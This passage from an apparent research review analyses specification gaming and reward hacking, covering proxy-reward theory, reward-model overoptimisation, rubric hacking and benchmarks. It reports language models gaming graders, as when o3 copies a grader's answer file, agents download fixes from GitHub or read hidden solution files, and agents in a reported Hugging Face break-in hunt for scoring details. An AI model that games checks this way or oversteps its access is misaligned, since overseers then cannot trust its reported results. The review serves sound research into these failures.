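Rewards often omit something the designer cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model in which a person values a set of attributes of the world but the proxy reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

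Their example is a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage of optimisation | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
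|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The numbers in the table are only illustrative, but they follow the pattern in the paper. Optimising the proxy helps at first, so someone who stopped watching at the best point would think the proxy was good.

The loss in this example is small because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value can end up below any chosen level if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough and if, for every level u, the possible states with a true value of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough for this, given some technical assumptions.

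The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimises it fully. Under these assumptions, a proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes has the same problem as one that includes two. One remedy in the paper is to make the system leave omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Another is to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources.

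### How much optimisation can a learned reward take?

Neither theory gives the point at which a real learned reward starts to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this point carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

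They then optimised a language model against each small reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to its answers before and after optimisation. With d as its square root, the gold score relative to the starting model was approximately

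best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β how fast the gain wears off. Both can depend on the reward model and the method.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero by d = 5. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

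Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could optimise against them for longer and reach a higher gold score. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less. Gold scores peaked at about the same divergence for the versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger version therefore gamed the reward no more than the smaller one did, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

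Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then raises the true reward by half as much as the proxy score, and stronger selection never lowers it. A decline therefore suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

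The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests why fresh feedback helped in the Atari games. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model at k points, so that each stage covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the score. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and it must stop working for very large k.

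Their gold model is also a learned model, so the experiment covers only the gap between the small reward model and its labels, not the gap between labels and what people want. The simulated hand failed because of that second gap. They also point out that none of their models was powerful enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a maximum divergence of K, they find that the true reward gained over the starting model grows roughly as

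√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can identify at most the best of those answers. If the answers' true rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of the best one grows only as the square root of log M.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gold score, far more than formulas in which reward grows with M or √M. For the smallest reward model, though, plain log M fitted about as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only about 1.4, so more data improves a learned reward slowly, and optimising harder helps only if K grows no faster than log M. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train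 the language model, so reinforcement learning might behave differently.

### Larger and more accurate reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this accuracy can be misleading. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results.

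At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the writer with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge from early in its training, which was 79.2 percent accurate, trained a better writer than a later version that was 82.3 percent accurate. Accuracy on human-written stories doesn't guarantee accuracy on the stories a model writes after it has been trained to score well with the judge.

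Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the writer. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest writer reached the highest peak rating, but its rating began to fall after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the next largest writer. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their data don't establish this.

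The result also depends heavily on the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story by the writer trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of them, hardly better than chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of such a writer began with the same line. The writers may have learned to exploit a preference that the small judges shared with the gold judge.

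*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one with a deliberate flaw such as a made-up authority, a missing reasoning step or a missing caveat. In the legal and policy questions, which were more than half of the test, the two answers had about the same length and structure. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the good answer.

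| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest model scored below one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, so size alone didn't make a reward model robust. But these models also differ in their training. The two InternLM2 models give the best size comparison, and the larger one scored about ten points higher, which is consistent with Gao's finding that larger reward models are better when everything else stays the same. An average can also hide a serious weakness. The GRM model preferred the good answer in 74 percent of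 all pairs, but in only 21 percent of those where the flawed answer had dropped its caveats, so a system trained on that reward could game it through this weakness alone.

### Rewards made of many written criteria

Rubrics, like those that Dai and colleagues repaired, are perhaps the most direct way to make a reward more detailed. A language model checks each answer against every criterion in the rubric. If every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is

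reward = (weight of the criteria judged met) / (total weight of all criteria).

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with such rubrics. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that three frontier models unanimously judged unmet.

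With the weak grader, this share of wrong credit rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. In a repeat of the medical experiment with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrong credit again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. In this setting, the quality of the grader mattered much more than the size of the trained model.

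Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that had only one of the two things a criterion required. Graders also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or because the answer was roughly on topic.

Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong grader, judges from three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when they didn't see it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. This is reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if we accept the judgments made without the rubric as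 the true reward.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9 percent went to criteria that required an answer to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical model, if conciseness and accuracy are treated as attributes that the proxy gives little weight to and that the system sacrifices for attributes with more weight.

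The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Their judges were all language models, though on individual criteria the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults. This should help with the faults designers think of, but listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Designers would probably have to keep adding criteria as training turns up new faults, much as Singh's robot had to keep asking about its most promising images.

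## Does gaming depend on a narrow environment or a particular level of difficulty?

The experiments on model size and learned rewards mostly kept the environment fixed. The effect of the environment is harder to test, partly because "narrow" can mean several things. The environment may be a closed simulator, where nothing outside the program affects the outcome. It may vary little, as when every race uses the same course, or it may contain only one task. Most of the older examples are narrow in all three ways, and the lists don't record how difficult the tasks were.

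### Gaming in physical hardware

Gaming doesn't require a simulator. At least four of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* involve physical equipment. The line-following robot that moved backwards was a Lego robot that ran the learning algorithm on board (Vamplew, 2004, *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*). The Roomba that learned to drive backwards was an ordinary vacuum cleaner, although the only source for that story is its owner's tweet.

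The other two entries are evolved circuits. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 logic cells on a real chip. A computer loaded the candidates onto the chip one at a time and calculated

fitness = |k₁A − k₂B| / 10,

where A and B are the circuit's total outputs during five bursts of each frequency. When k₁ and k₂ were both 1, evolution got stuck on useless circuits that just connected the input to the output. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so these circuits scored something for doing nothing. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero.

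The list includes this experiment for a different reason. The final circuit depended on cells with no wired path to its output, perhaps because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. This is a weak example of gaming, because the circuit told the two frequencies apart perfectly, as Thompson wanted. It made mistakes only when the chip was hotter or colder than during evolution, and it scored about 7 percent lower on another part of the chip.

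*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a clearer case. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz. Random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some circuits got high scores by acting as radios. They used the tracks on a circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough to pass as oscillation during a two-millisecond measurement.

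Nobody would have thought to include those radio waves in a simulation. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the interactions its designer chose to model, whereas a physical circuit can respond to anything that reaches it. Physical environments may therefore offer more exploits than simulators, but finding them takes longer. Thompson's equipment needed five seconds to test each candidate, and the experiment took two to three weeks. A simulated system can often make far more attempts in that time, so we can't tell from these cases whether gaming is more or less common in hardware.

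Software environments also differ in how closed they are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, with access to files and a command line. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It instead found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two calls.

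Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment, with fewer readable files, stricter checks and protected scoring code. The hack rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 percent). The same models therefore hacked more in the more open environment, but the hardening also removed flaws, so the comparison tests the effect of repairs as much as the effect of openness.

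### Variation within a task

Thompson suggested evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that the circuits couldn't rely on the quirks of one chip. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. They trained agents on many computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the right end.

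This is goal misgeneralisation, not specification gaming. The reward was correct, since running right earned nothing without the coin. The agents learned to run right rather than to get the coin because both goals led to the same behaviour in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing the coin in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. This is surprising, because an agent loses very little by ignoring the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a program that only made random moves to the right got about 55 percent of randomly placed coins. (The trained agent got 59 percent, so most of its apparent success was probably luck.) If 2 percent of levels have random coins, an agent that always runs right misses only about 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9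 percent, of all coins.

The kind of variation matters. The original levels had many different layouts, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right end. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over quite a large area before their agents stopped relying on its usual location.

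These results are only indirect evidence about gaming. Variation worked in CoinRun because the reward was correct, so every level with a coin in an unusual place favoured the intended goal. With a flawed reward, new levels help only if the exploit stops paying in them. Suppose a boat earns 100 points for racing on any course. Circling earns 120 on courses with reappearing targets, which make up a share v of all courses, and 20 on the others. A program that always circles averages

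120v + 20(1 − v) = 20 + 100v,

which is more than 100 only if v is above 0.8. If half the courses have these targets, always racing is better than always circling. But a program that can recognise those courses does best by circling there and racing elsewhere, so it would still game half of them. A hundred new courses that all had the targets would make no difference.

### Training on many tasks

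*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 120 billion parameters in 147 environments. These contained 2.2 million tasks in fields ranging from software to finance and healthcare. Groups of up to nine agents, all running the same model, worked on each task. During training, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code.

Many of the fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or incorrect grades and were unrelated to gaming. The table covers the flaws that could reward the wrong behaviour. One environment can appear in several rows.

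| Flaw | Environments with a fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers visible to the agent | 60 | Feedback listed the hidden tests by name |
| Constant answers score well | 16 | An interpreter printed "error" for every program |
| Agent can delegate the work | 15 | A server meant to be in Rust started a Python server |
| Solutions recoverable from the environment | 14 | The project's history contained the fix |
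| Badly designed reward | 11 | Reward grew with the number of tool calls |
| Stored answers score well | 2 | A compiler looked up outputs in a table |

At least 60 environments therefore had such a flaw, though not every flaw was necessarily exploited. Zarov and colleagues don't give an overall hack rate, but they describe many exploits. The compiler's table, which resembles the one in SpecBench, scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. In the interpreter environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that a program would get for printing "error" every time.

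Closing one loophole sometimes led agents to use another. In several environments, agents had to fix bugs that a project's developers had already fixed, and the solution was still in the project's history. After the team removed this history, one audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Models in *Maco-RL* (2026), which also trained on a mixture of tasks, copied fixes from version history too, and found spare copies of code they were supposed to write.

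Gaming therefore doesn't require training on only one task. But a defender of the narrow-environment rule could reply that Zarov and colleagues used 147 narrow environments, each with its own fixed scoring program. An agent that keeps seeing the same test programs can store their outputs, whatever else it learns in between. This objection is reasonable for the compiler example but less convincing for the version-history exploit, which works in many different software projects.

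More environments also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each environment has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all 147 are sound is 0.98¹⁴⁷, or about 5 percent. So training on more tasks could lower the hack rate in each one while increasing the number of exploits developers have to find.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved large models in a much broader environment. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that they mainly seemed to be looking for information about the test's scoring.

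### Harder tasks and harder exploits

The older anecdotes contain hints that difficulty affects gaming. Irpan's navigation agent learned to leave the room at once partly because the goal was hard to reach, but the anecdote doesn't include an easier version of the task for comparison.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies difficulty across five levels in each of three games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. The Tower of Hanoi went from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle went from 5 random scrambling moves to 50. Every game had a planted bug and a hidden file containing the solution. Five models played each version ten times, and the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of any single rate, so the overall trend is more reliable than the individual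 rates.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how difficulty can make an exploit more useful. The player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least

2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The planted bug let players break the rule about larger disks. They could then move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and stack the others on top of it, which takes

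2n − 1 moves.

The bug saves only two moves with three disks (5 instead of 7), but 114 with seven disks (13 instead of 127). A harder game therefore makes honest play less likely to succeed and increases the number of moves that cheating saves.

In a separate Wordle experiment, by contrast, hack rates fell as the exploit became harder. The researchers hid the solution file progressively better, until it was encrypted and deep inside a crowded set of folders. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. The easiest version probably overstates how willing models are to cheat, because a model might reasonably take being told the file's location as permission to read it.

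Thaman compared standard and hard versions of the same tasks. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, misleading extra material and more checks, but they offered the same exploits. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. None of the 13 models hacked less on the hard versions, and on average the hack rate about doubled. The table shows six of the models.

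| Model | Hack rate, standard tasks | Hack rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For models whose hacking rates started near zero, the individual increases could be due to chance. But if each model were equally likely to hack more or less on the hard tasks, the probability of all 13 hacking more would be 1 in 8,192. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because several models came from the same company and all of them faced the same tasks.

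11 of the 13 models also hacked on the standard tasks, so gaming wasn't limited to hard ones. The model often mattered more than the difficulty, as o3 hacked far more on standard tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on hard ones. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked only on the hard tasks, so a developer who tested it only on the standard ones would have wrongly concluded that it never hacks.

The two-skills explanation predicts these results. Harder tasks lower the chance that a model can do the task honestly (h). If the model has a 0.2 chance of finding the exploit (e) and a 0.1 chance of cheating when it could do the task honestly (q), lowering h from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the hack rate from 3.8 to 9.2 percent. Hiding the solution file reduces hacking by lowering e.

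Difficulty may involve more than the amount of work. Thaman also joined steps into chains, where each step needed the results of earlier ones. Hack rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The extra chances to cheat in a longer chain would only explain a gradual rise. If the chance were 1 percent at every step, the hack rate would go from 3.9 percent for four steps to 4.9 percent for five. Thaman suggests that the rate jumps because the fifth step is the first that agents can't check for themselves, since the grader uses hidden data or limits. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass may be more likely to take a shortcut.

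### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have varied only the breadth of training while keeping the model and the flaw in the reward the same. Such an experiment would compare two cells of the eight-cell grid that differ only in environment.

In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to hack problems that all had the same loophole, whereas Qwen models hardly learned to hack EleutherAI's more varied problems. This is the closest available comparison, but the two studies also used different model sizes and exploits.

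Researchers could test directly whether gaming depends on a narrow environment by training copies of one model on coding problems with a known loophole. Some copies would see only these problems, while others would also get 10 or 100 other kinds of task with sound rewards. Researchers would then compare how often the copies hack the original problems. They would need to repeat this with several loopholes, because how often a model uses one exploit is a poor guide to how often it uses another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited planted bugs in 36 percent of runs but never read its opponent's private instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs in only 8 percent of runs but read the instructions in 34 percent.

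Every copy should also get the same number of attempts at the original problems, even though the broader mixtures would then need much more training in total. If every copy got the same total training instead, the original problems might make up only a hundredth of the broadest mixture. The model might then miss a rare exploit because it had fewer attempts, and breadth would wrongly seem to prevent gaming.

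Another version could put the same loophole in the added tasks. If the model then learned to hack the original problems sooner, hacking would be carrying over between kinds of task, and broader training would be making gaming worse.
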